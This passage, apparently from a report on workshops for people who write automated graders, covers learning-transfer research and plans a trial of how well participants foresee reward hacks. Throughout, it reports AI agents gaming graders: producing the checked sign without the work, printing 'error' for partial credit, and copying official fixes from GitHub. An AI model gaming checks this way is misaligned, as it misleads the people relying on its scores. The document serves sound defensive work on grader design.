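Banning agents is the simplest choice for a short exercise in one room, and it shows what participants can do themselves. But participants will have agents in their jobs, and a ban doesn't teach them when to distrust those agents. Allowing agents from the start is more realistic, but most participants would probably do what Tang and colleagues' players did. The organisers would then have well-hardened graders but wouldn't know whether any of the participants understood them.

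Before running an agent, I would have participants read the task and grader without AI, write down the flaws they expect, and say what an honest solution must achieve. They would then run the agent and compare what it does with their predictions. Someone working on the customer table might predict that an agent could keep only one row, and then see it give each duplicate a new customer number instead. Once the agent has proposed a repair to the grader, the participant should look for an honest solution that the repaired grader would reject.

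None of these organisers or researchers tested this rule, so the case for it is inferred. It fits what Tang and colleagues saw, because it makes people think before they can delegate. In *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 2026), an experienced CTF player makes a similar point about chess, where people train and analyse games with computers but can't use them during a match. The CTF player also worries that beginners will rely on AI before they have built the instincts it replaces.

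Participants could still write a careless prediction to get to the agent sooner, so the prediction has to count towards the score. In a feedback survey for another 2026 event, reported in *CTFs and AI*, 30% of players said they just wanted to win, with or without AI. Organisers can make the rule easier to follow by handing out the task and grader on paper and asking everyone to close their laptops for 20 minutes. At an online event, they would mostly have to trust participants, and a large prize would make that harder.

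## Running the session so that the lessons carry over

Participants who correctly predict what an agent will do to the customer table may have learned only about customer tables. The organisers want them to notice a similar gap in a new rubric three months later. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with students and short puzzles, and have found that people often fail to apply a solution they already know to a new problem.

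### Why a solved puzzle often doesn't help with the next

The classic experiments, by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, used a puzzle about a doctor. Strong rays would destroy a patient's stomach tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path. The doctor can solve this by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people think of this without help.

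Some people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. The story contains the answer to the doctor's puzzle, but most readers didn't use it until somebody told them it might help. Needham and Begg (1991) report that stating the story's principle or drawing a diagram of it rarely helped. But in 1983, Gick and Holyoak had people also read about a fire chief whose helpers stand in a circle and throw their buckets of water at once, then describe what the two stories had in common. These people were more likely to solve the puzzle without a hint.

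Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether students benefited from comparing two stories or just from reading a second one. Without a hint, 47% of the students who compared the stories solved the puzzle, against 16% of those who only read them. After a hint, the totals rose to 68% and 74%, so the second group had known enough to solve it but hadn't noticed that the stories applied. Each group had only 19 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

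The benefit almost disappeared in the next experiment, when students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before they saw the puzzle. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it unprompted, about the same as the 10% of those who hadn't. Results were only slightly worse after a week's delay, so Catrambone and Holyoak suspect that the change of setting caused most of the drop. This is a problem for workshops, because participants return to a very different setting, where they work at their own desks, under deadlines, and with a grader that doesn't resemble the one they broke.

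Catrambone and Holyoak got much better results by adding a third example, asking pointed questions about what the examples shared, and wording the puzzle to draw attention to the shared feature. A week later, 74% of students solved the puzzle without a hint. The experiment had only 23 students and no comparison group, but in an earlier experiment with the same wording, only 23% of those who had compared two stories solved it after a week. We can't tell from the later experiment whether the third example or the questions mattered more. Students also won't have the help of such wording in practice, because real graders won't be reworded to make their flaws easier to see.

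### Recognising, recalling and applying

To transfer a lesson to a new problem, a person has to recognise that it applies, recall it, and use it. Someone who beat the customer-table grader by leaving one row might see no connection with a customer service rubric. They might also see the connection but forget the lesson, or remember it but not know how to apply it to the rubric.

*Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021) describes two experiments on which step of transfer causes difficulty. Students watched a 15-minute video and practised with feedback to learn to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even if it sounds wrong. The test then included the same logic in short news items (near transfer) and in an unfamiliar kind of puzzle (far transfer). In one such puzzle, four medical files each show either a cause of death or whether doctors carried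 out an autopsy. The student must choose which files to open to check the rule that every unnatural death leads to an autopsy. The answer is the files marked "unnatural death" and "no autopsy", because only those could break the rule.

During the transfer questions, one group got no help. Another was told that the rules from the lesson applied, a third was told this and also had to write down the rules from memory, and a fourth got a sheet with the rules on it. Telling students that the rules applied should have helped if they had mainly failed to recognise this themselves, and the sheet should have helped if they had mainly forgotten the rules. Neither made a significant difference, either in the laboratory (188 of 196 psychology students analysed) or in the classroom (97 of 104 science students analysed). The researchers conclude that students mostly had trouble applying what they knew.

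The students did improve. In the laboratory, the average near-transfer score rose from 25% of the maximum to 61%, and the far-transfer score from 17% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing similar questions twice, and there was no untrained group to compare against. The experiments could also have missed a small benefit from the help. Among the laboratory students who wrote down the rules, those who remembered more of them did better on both kinds of question, so memory probably played some part.

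The doctor's puzzle suggests that the main obstacle is noticing that a lesson is relevant, while these experiments suggest it is applying the lesson. The results probably differ because students who have just had a lesson on logic hardly need to be told that logic is relevant. Workshop participants will be in the same position at the end of the day, but a month later they will be more like the people who had read about the general and didn't think of his story when working on the puzzle.

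The session should therefore give people practice at applying a lesson to unfamiliar graders, with feedback. The employer can help them recognize when the lesson applies by supplying a hint. For example, the form for submitting a grader could include the question "What else would get full marks?" In Catrambone and Holyoak's second experiment, among students who had compared the stories, a hint raised the share who solved the puzzle after half an hour from 11% to 71%.

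### Right and wrong answers side by side

A Dutch classroom experiment with 170 first-year students gives some reason to doubt that showing a flawed grader next to its repaired version is enough to teach the lesson. The students learned to avoid two kinds of reasoning error, such as rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion sounds false. For example, if everything you can smoke is healthy, it does follow that cigarettes are healthy. They then practised in one of four ways: comparing a correct solution with a flawed one, studying only correct solutions, studying only flawed ones, or solving problems themselves.

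Students' average score on the kinds of question they had practised rose from 27% to 50% that day. The 155 students retested three weeks later averaged 56%. After nine months, 82 students averaged 63%, but by then they had taken three more lessons on critical thinking. Students did about equally well with each of the four ways of practising.

They also did about equally well on two kinds of question that students had not practised, but scores were low. The 82 students who took the last test averaged 19% on these questions after three weeks and 25% after nine months. They had not answered any such questions before the training, so the experiment can't show whether the training helped students answer them.

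This is fairly weak evidence against comparison. The transfer score came from only four questions and was unreliable, and students who compared solutions practised for about eight and a half minutes, while those who studied only one kind of solution practised for about 14. The result may also depend on what the students compared. They saw two answers to the same problem, which can show what went wrong in that problem. The stories of the general and the fire chief involve different problems, so comparing them shows what the problems share. Comparing a grader with its repaired version is like comparing two answers to the same problem, so participants should probably compare hacks from unrelated tasks to draw out a general lesson.

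### Comparing cases at work

This kind of comparison has helped adults learn a professional skill. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation to novices and found that those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same cases separately. More help with the comparison also led novices to apply more of what they had learned in a face-to-face negotiation.

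A later experiment is closer to a workshop for people who write graders. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) worked with 124 management consultants who averaged about 15 years of work experience. The consultants read two cases in which people who disagreed about the future signed a contract whose terms depended on what happened. For example, a buyer who doubts a seller's forecast can agree to pay more only if the forecast comes true. Half the consultants compared the cases, and half answered questions about each in turn. All of them then recalled an example from their own experience and negotiated a new case in pairs.

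| | Compared the cases | Studied them separately |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated the whole principle | 44 of 64 | 24 of 60 |
| Recalled an example that fully fitted it | 35 of 64 | 21 of 60 |
| Pairs that used it in the negotiation | 59% | 33% |

Comparing two new cases also helped people recall old ones, so grader authors who compare two hacks may remember a grader of their own that has the same flaw and may still be in use. However, the consultants negotiated soon after reading the cases, so the experiment doesn't show what they did back at work.

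### A timetable for one day

The timetable below is for teams of about three working on the customer table or a task of similar size. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Time | Activity | What participants produce |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Rules, written permission and one worked hack | Questions about the rules |
| 9:20 | Write a grader | A grader that runs |
| 10:20 | List its flaws on paper, without AI | A list, and a sentence on what honest work must achieve |
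| 10:45 | Break | |
| 11:00 | Attack another team's grader | Working hacks, each with an explanation |
| 12:00 | Predict how a model will attack their own grader | A probability for each flaw |
| 12:15 | Lunch, while the models run | |
| 13:15 | Watch recordings of the model's attempts | Flaws that the team missed |
| 13:50 | Repair the grader | A version that stops the hacks and accepts honest work |
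| 14:45 | Break | |
| 15:00 | Compare hacks from different tasks | One sentence on their shared cause |
| 15:45 | Apply that sentence to an environment from their own job | A possible flaw and a way to test it |
| 16:45 | Report flaws to the graders' authors | A short written report |

The models should have time to finish their attempts over lunch if several run in parallel. The organisers should run some attempts with ordinary instructions and others with an instruction to hack, and tell participants which is which. The ordinary runs show whether the forecasts were right, and the others are more likely to expose flaws the team missed.

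For the comparison at 15:00, organisers should prepare cards in advance, because the hacks that teams happen to find may not share a cause. One set could describe the customer table with a single row, the agent that flooded a server instead of exploiting its vulnerability, and the agent that added a required setting as a comment. These look quite different, so participants need questions to direct them:

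- What did the grader's author want?
- What did the grader check?
- How did the agent satisfy the check without doing what the author wanted?
- What sentence is true of all three cases?

A good answer to the last question would be that each grader looked for a sign that usually comes with the work, and the agent produced the sign without doing the work. "Set a minimum number of rows" would be a poor answer, because it covers only one card. Similarly, students in Catrambone and Holyoak's study who compared stories freely often mentioned irrelevant similarities, such as a hero who saved the day. When students were asked detailed questions, 86% mentioned a relevant feature, compared with 26% of those asked more general questions.

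Participants then look for the same cause in their own work. Someone responsible for a customer service environment might realise that its grader counts tickets marked "closed", and that an agent can mark them closed without answering anyone. They should write down the exact submission that would exploit this and ask a colleague whether it would work. People who can't share their employer's environment can bring a description with the details changed.

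The consultants in Gentner and colleagues' study spent about 45 minutes reading the cases, writing about them and recalling cases of their own, so the last part of the day needs more than ten minutes. If the morning is likely to overrun, it would be better to shorten the attack on the other team's grader or hand out a half-finished grader at the start.

### When to give hints

Beginners can spend most of an hour stuck on something that has little to do with the lesson. In *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues watched 37 beginners make 51 attempts at exercises in binary exploitation (making a compiled program misbehave by giving it unexpected input). Each attempt lasted up to an hour, with a stronger hint every ten minutes: first the name of the vulnerability, then its location, a general strategy, the first steps and finally individual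 help. Participants solved 41% of the exercises and reached the last step in all but one.

Much of the trouble was technical. For example, 24 participants forgot to reverse the bytes in a memory address, and eight had a solution that worked on their own copy of the program but not on the server. Mattei and colleagues recommend aiming hints at problems like these. In a session on graders, organisers should fix such problems immediately and give participants a single command that submits an attempt and prints both the proxy and true scores.

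Organisers should give hints about the flaw itself more slowly, because participants are there to practise finding it. But they should still give them eventually. Thirty of the beginners couldn't identify the vulnerability until they got a hint, partly because they didn't know what to search for. After participants have listed their own grader's flaws unaided, organisers could give them the list of eight kinds of flaw, so that they have some vocabulary for the attack.

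If a team has made no progress after 15 minutes, a facilitator could ask a question, such as which of the grader's inputs the team could change. If the team is still stuck at 30 minutes, the facilitator could point to the relevant part of the grader, and at 45 minutes could show a working hack and ask the team to explain it and find another. These times are guesses, since Mattei and colleagues tried only one schedule. Organisers won't know all the flaws in a grader that another team wrote that morning, so they should keep a spare grader with known flaws and prepared hints.

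Elapsed time is only a rough guide to when a participant needs help. Mattei and colleagues noticed that stuck participants either tried many commands or searches in quick succession without a clear aim, or paused for a long time with no new ideas. A long pause can also mean that someone is thinking, so a facilitator should ask before helping.

### What goes wrong in the room

Sometimes an expert takes the keyboard and solves everything. The team's score climbs quickly, but the other two members stop asking questions. The facilitator can have the least experienced member explain each hack before it counts, and give the expert a grader from an unfamiliar field. A security engineer who finds an exposed results file in two minutes may take much longer to see what is wrong with a rubric for medical advice. Someone working alone can also finish an exercise without learning from it by letting a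 language model do the work. One of Mattei and colleagues' participants got a model to solve an exercise and then couldn't accurately explain why the solution worked.

Participants may also learn tricks tied to one tool. They will write notes like "replace the timer function" or "check for comments in the settings file", which are useful only for graders with a timer or a settings file. The facilitator can ask them to rewrite each note without naming a tool, file or command, then find an example of the same problem in a task that involves no code. If they can't, they probably don't yet understand why the trick worked.

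Teams can easily neglect repair because a successful attack is more exciting than a patch. At 13:50 some teams will still be trying to hack their neighbours, and at 14:40 they will add a rule that blocks the previous day's attack and declare the grader fixed. Organisers should stop awarding points for attacks when the repair period begins and test each repair in front of the team that wrote it.

The easiest failure to miss is that nobody writes down the general lesson. The discussion is lively, but the sheets are blank or say "be more careful". Participants may not make the connection by themselves. In Gentner and colleagues' study, only 17% of the consultants who studied the two cases separately linked them, although the cases were on consecutive pages. The facilitator should collect a written sentence from each person, not each team, before anyone starts on their own environment.

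### Does practice at cheating make cheating seem acceptable?

Some employers will worry that a day of rewarded cheating makes cheating look normal. This is reasonable, because people who build environments can profit from flawed graders. A contractor paid by the task could deliver work that satisfies only the buyer's automatic checks, and a developer could tune a model to a benchmark's weak spots before publishing its score.

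The exercises described so far offer only indirect, mixed evidence about whether taking part changes anyone's honesty. Some participants held themselves to stricter rules than the organisers set. Mattei and colleagues repeatedly encouraged people to use anything they could find online, but ten were reluctant to read walkthroughs of similar challenges, and one said that doing so "wasn't in the spirit of the challenge". They knew that a researcher was watching, which may have made them more scrupulous. Elsewhere, students in Singapore copied flags from classmates, and many teams at a 2026 university CTF ignored its ban on AI, but those people might have cheated anyway. To measure an exercise's effect on honesty, researchers would have to compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

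Organisers can still reduce the risk by giving teams written permission with clear limits and requiring a final report, so that breaking a grader includes telling its author how it was done. Teams should earn points for a clear report, and anyone who finds a flaw in a live grader while working on their own environment should tell its owner that day.

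## Testing whether participants foresee more reward hacks afterwards

A fairly simple trial could show whether the one-day exercise makes people better at foreseeing reward hacks. Organisers would randomly assign people who write graders to either the exercise or an alternative. A week later, everyone would get an unfamiliar environment, including the grader's code, and have an hour to list its flaws without AI. Organisers would then compare the lists with the flaws found through an independent audit and model runs.

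As with forecasts, participants should submit their lists before any model runs in the environment. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a similar comparison at a UK cancer centre. Seven staff listed 36 ways lung radiotherapy could go wrong, and the researchers compared the list with 38 incidents reported over two years. The list missed 13 of the incidents (34%). But the service was already running, so the staff may have remembered some of the problems they listed.

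### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure the quality of a participant's list. *Recall* is the share of known flaws the participant predicted, and *precision* is the share of the participant's predictions that were correct.

Suppose the environment has ten known flaws. A participant makes eight predictions, and four of them match different known flaws. Recall is 4/10, or 0.4, and precision is 4/8, or 0.5.

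Recall should be the main measure, because missing a flaw usually does more harm than spending a few minutes on a false alarm. Organisers still need to measure precision, since anyone can raise their recall by listing everything that could conceivably go wrong.

Excluding vague predictions can distort precision. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a study of threat analysis in the car industry, one team listed 27 threats. The researchers judged 12 correct and excluded the other 15 because the team had given too little information. None counted as wrong, so the team's precision was 1. It would have been 12/27, or 0.44, if the vague threats had counted as wrong. In a trial on graders, a prediction should count only if it describes a submission and explains why it would score well without doing the task.

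Simple recall also weights every flaw equally. Suppose an environment has 100 tasks, nine flaws that each affect one task, and a writable results file that affects all of them. A participant who lists the other nine flaws but misses the results file gets a recall of 0.9, even though an agent could use that file to hack every task. Organisers should therefore also report what share of the hackable tasks each participant's predictions cover.

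### Finding the flaws to compare against

Organisers can't calculate recall without knowing what participants missed. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), which compared two ways of listing security threats, measured precision but not recall because it had not identified the missed threats.

An audit won't find everything. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains groups of AI agents to work together. Its developers audited their environments before training but write that "the real test came during training". They eventually merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories, although some repaired broken tasks rather than closing loopholes. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with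 exactly that score. Organisers can look for similar clusters of identical scores in their own runs.

Model runs miss flaws too, because a model that has found an easy hack is less likely to try another. The *Avalon-M1* developers removed the official fixes from the version history of one set of coding tasks. In a later audit, 24 of 66 attempts got the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Organisers should therefore repair the flaws they find and run the models again.

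Organisers also need to check that each hack is one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, told a model to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the bug. When the model couldn't see the official fix, 31% of its successful "exploits" were that fix. Running an exploit shows that it passes, but organisers have to compare it with the true score to know that it is a hack.

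The overlap between the audit and the model runs gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Potts, Anderson and colleagues used this approach in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), at a service for patients taking blood thinners. Two groups of five staff, each using a different method, listed 61 and 72 risks. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, and the researchers estimated that about 190 risks might exist.

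Suppose the audit finds eight flaws in the test environment and the model runs find six, four of which the audit also found. That makes ten known flaws. The audit found two-thirds of the flaws that the models found. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are about 12 in total, so about two are still missing. The true total is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for an auditor to find are often easy for a model to find too.

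### When a participant finds something new

A participant may predict one of those missing flaws, and marking that prediction wrong would be unfair. Organisers should test every prediction that doesn't match a known flaw, add the valid ones to the list, and rescore everybody.

In the earlier example, suppose one of the participant's four unmatched predictions works. There are now 11 known flaws and the participant has found five, so recall rises to 5/11, or 0.45, and precision to 5/8, or 0.63. For another participant who found four of the original ten flaws but missed the new one, recall falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

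The organisers have to check both groups' unmatched predictions with equal care and finish the list before they compare the groups. They should also publish the scores based on the original ten flaws, so that readers can see whether the additions changed the result.

### What to compare the exercise with

The easiest comparison is with people who get no training, but it can only show whether the exercise is better than nothing. Comparing the exercise with a lecture of equal length on the same flaws would show whether the hands-on practice adds anything.

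A checklist, such as the 30 questions that Wang and colleagues wrote for people who build benchmarks, is probably the hardest alternative to outperform. Participants can read it during the test, so they don't have to remember anything. Handing it out takes minutes, while the exercise takes a day. This is also the most useful comparison for an employer, who has little reason to pay for the exercise if a checklist works as well.

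Experiments in software review suggest that the checklist may be weaker than it looks. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of code containing two security faults. The code could write a user's password to an error log, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to four sets of instructions:

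| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for them with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for them with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made a large difference, and the checklists added little or nothing. Everyone in a trial on graders should therefore get the same instruction to look for flaws. If only the trained group knew what to look for, the effect of a one-sentence reminder could be mistaken for the effect of the exercise.

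With about 40 people in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only an improvement of nearly 30 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from checklists. Earlier results are mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a student experiment in which a checklist helped reviewers find more defects and halved their false alarms, while Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading*, found no significant difference.

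Many of the reviewers who missed the weak scrambling despite having a checklist said they lacked the necessary knowledge. One had considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice. An exercise might do better than a checklist, because someone who has exploited a weakness should understand why it matters. The trial would test whether it does.

### How many people to recruit

The calculation below assumes that average recall is 0.30 in the comparison group and 0.45 after the exercise, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. These three numbers are guesses, and pilot data should replace them if possible.

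Organisers would normally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.15² = 43.6,

or 44 after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

This would be enough if everybody learned independently, but people in the same team tend to notice and miss the same things. Four teammates therefore provide less information than four strangers. The usual correction is to multiply by

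1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the team size and ICC is the correlation between scores within a team. With teams of four and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1.6. Each group then needs about 70 people, or 18 full teams, assuming that the comparison group also works in teams.

A correlation of 0.2 is fairly cautious. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10. But these figures come from classes and training sites, and four people who spend a day on the same grader may end up more alike.

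The size of the expected improvement matters much more. If a checklist raises the comparison group's recall to 0.35 or 0.40, the exercise has a smaller lead to demonstrate:

| Difference in recall | People per group, if independent | People per group, in teams of four | Teams per group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.15 | 44 | 70 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 98 | 157 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 392 | 628 | 157 |

Few organisations could run the trial in the last row. An employer would probably not pay for a day of training to gain 0.05 in recall anyway, so organisers should decide what improvement would justify the cost and recruit enough people to detect it.

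### After three months and on the job

Everyone should take a second test after three months, on another new environment. Half of each group should get environment A first and B later, and the other half the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like forgetting. Some people will have changed jobs or lost interest by then. If a fifth are likely to drop out, organisers should start with 23 teams per group instead of 18.

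Both tests use somebody else's grader, but employers care more about the graders participants write. The best workplace measure is the hackable-task ratio of the environments each group ships over about the next six months. An attacking model can measure this, as long as it has the same instructions, budget and access to code each time.

The choice of attacker makes a big difference. On the same 49 coding tasks, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack an average of 57.8%. If a company switched to a better attacker halfway through the trial, its graders could seem to have become much worse. Repeated runs also reveal more hackable tasks. The stronger model hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different tasks across all three.

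Suppose the exercise halves the ratio from 16%, the figure in Zhong and colleagues' audit, to 8%. If tasks were independent, about 255 tasks per group would be enough to detect the drop. But tasks in the same environment often share a flaw. With 20 tasks per environment and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would have to ship about 62 environments. If one flaw always exposed every task in an environment, each group would have to ship about 255 environments. Most companies can't supply that many, so the workplace results will usually be too imprecise to settle the question on their own.

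Organisers should also check that the new graders still accept honest work.

### What could spoil the result

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but results from keen volunteers may not apply to staff whose managers send them. Many participants may also drop out. Of the 522 people who opened Braz and colleagues' online experiment, only 150 provided usable data. A trial during paid working hours should lose far fewer people.

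Participants may have already seen a published environment or heard about the test from a colleague, so organisers should write new environments and test everyone on the same day. They should also ask participants not to discuss the exercise, because it would look less effective than it is if the comparison group learned its lessons.

Deciding whether a prediction matches a known flaw takes judgement. In Potts and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently matched their lists of risks and agreed only moderately at first (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A grader who wants the exercise to succeed, and knows who was trained, could easily give those participants the benefit of the doubt.

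Medical researchers have studied this kind of bias. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites reviews in which assessors who knew the patients' treatment exaggerated its effect by 27% to 68%. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reports results in the same direction but rates much of the evidence as low certainty. Hiding names may not be enough, because trained participants might use terms they learned during the exercises, such as "isolation failure". Someone outside the scoring team could first rewrite every prediction in plain words. Two people should then score each list independently.

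Wang and colleagues released their automated auditor in a form that a coding agent can run with a single command, so participants should take both tests in a supervised room to keep them from getting help from AI.

Participants will have agents at work, though, so organisers should also run an agent on each test environment and see which flaws participants predict that the agent misses. If the agent finds seven of the ten flaws, a participant who predicts four of those seven has a recall of 0.4 but adds nothing to the agent's list. Another who predicts only two of the remaining three is more useful to the employer, despite a recall of 0.2. The agent should be different from any used in the audit, because otherwise it would be scored against a list of flaws it helped to compile.

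### A cheaper version for a team of ten

In a team of ten, two people can organise the test and the other eight can take part. The organisers choose two environments that the participants haven't seen and look for flaws in both, with help from an agent. Before the exercise, four participants list the flaws in environment A and four list those in environment B. A week after the exercise, each group does the same for the other environment. Each list takes an hour, so testing uses 16 hours of participants' time. The model runs should happen after the second test.

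The test can't separate the effect of the exercise from the benefit of having taken a similar test before, and it can't show whether a checklist would have worked better. If individual gains in recall have a standard deviation of 0.25, a test with eight people would reliably detect only a very large average improvement, of about 0.3. An average rise from 0.30 to 0.45 would be encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

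The small version is still useful for finding problems before a larger trial. If two scorers can't agree on which predictions are correct, or everyone finds nine of the ten flaws, the test needs more work. The team also learns what its members tend to miss. If seven of the eight overlook the same kind of flaw, that kind of flaw should go on the company's checklist, whether or not the exercise improved anyone's score.

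Several companies could pool the results of small trials to get a firmer answer. Each would randomly assign one team of four to the exercise and another to the checklist, using the same test environments and scoring rules. The checklist team could take the exercise after the three-month test. Detecting a difference of 0.15 requires 18 teams per group, so 18 companies would be enough, with eight participants from each.
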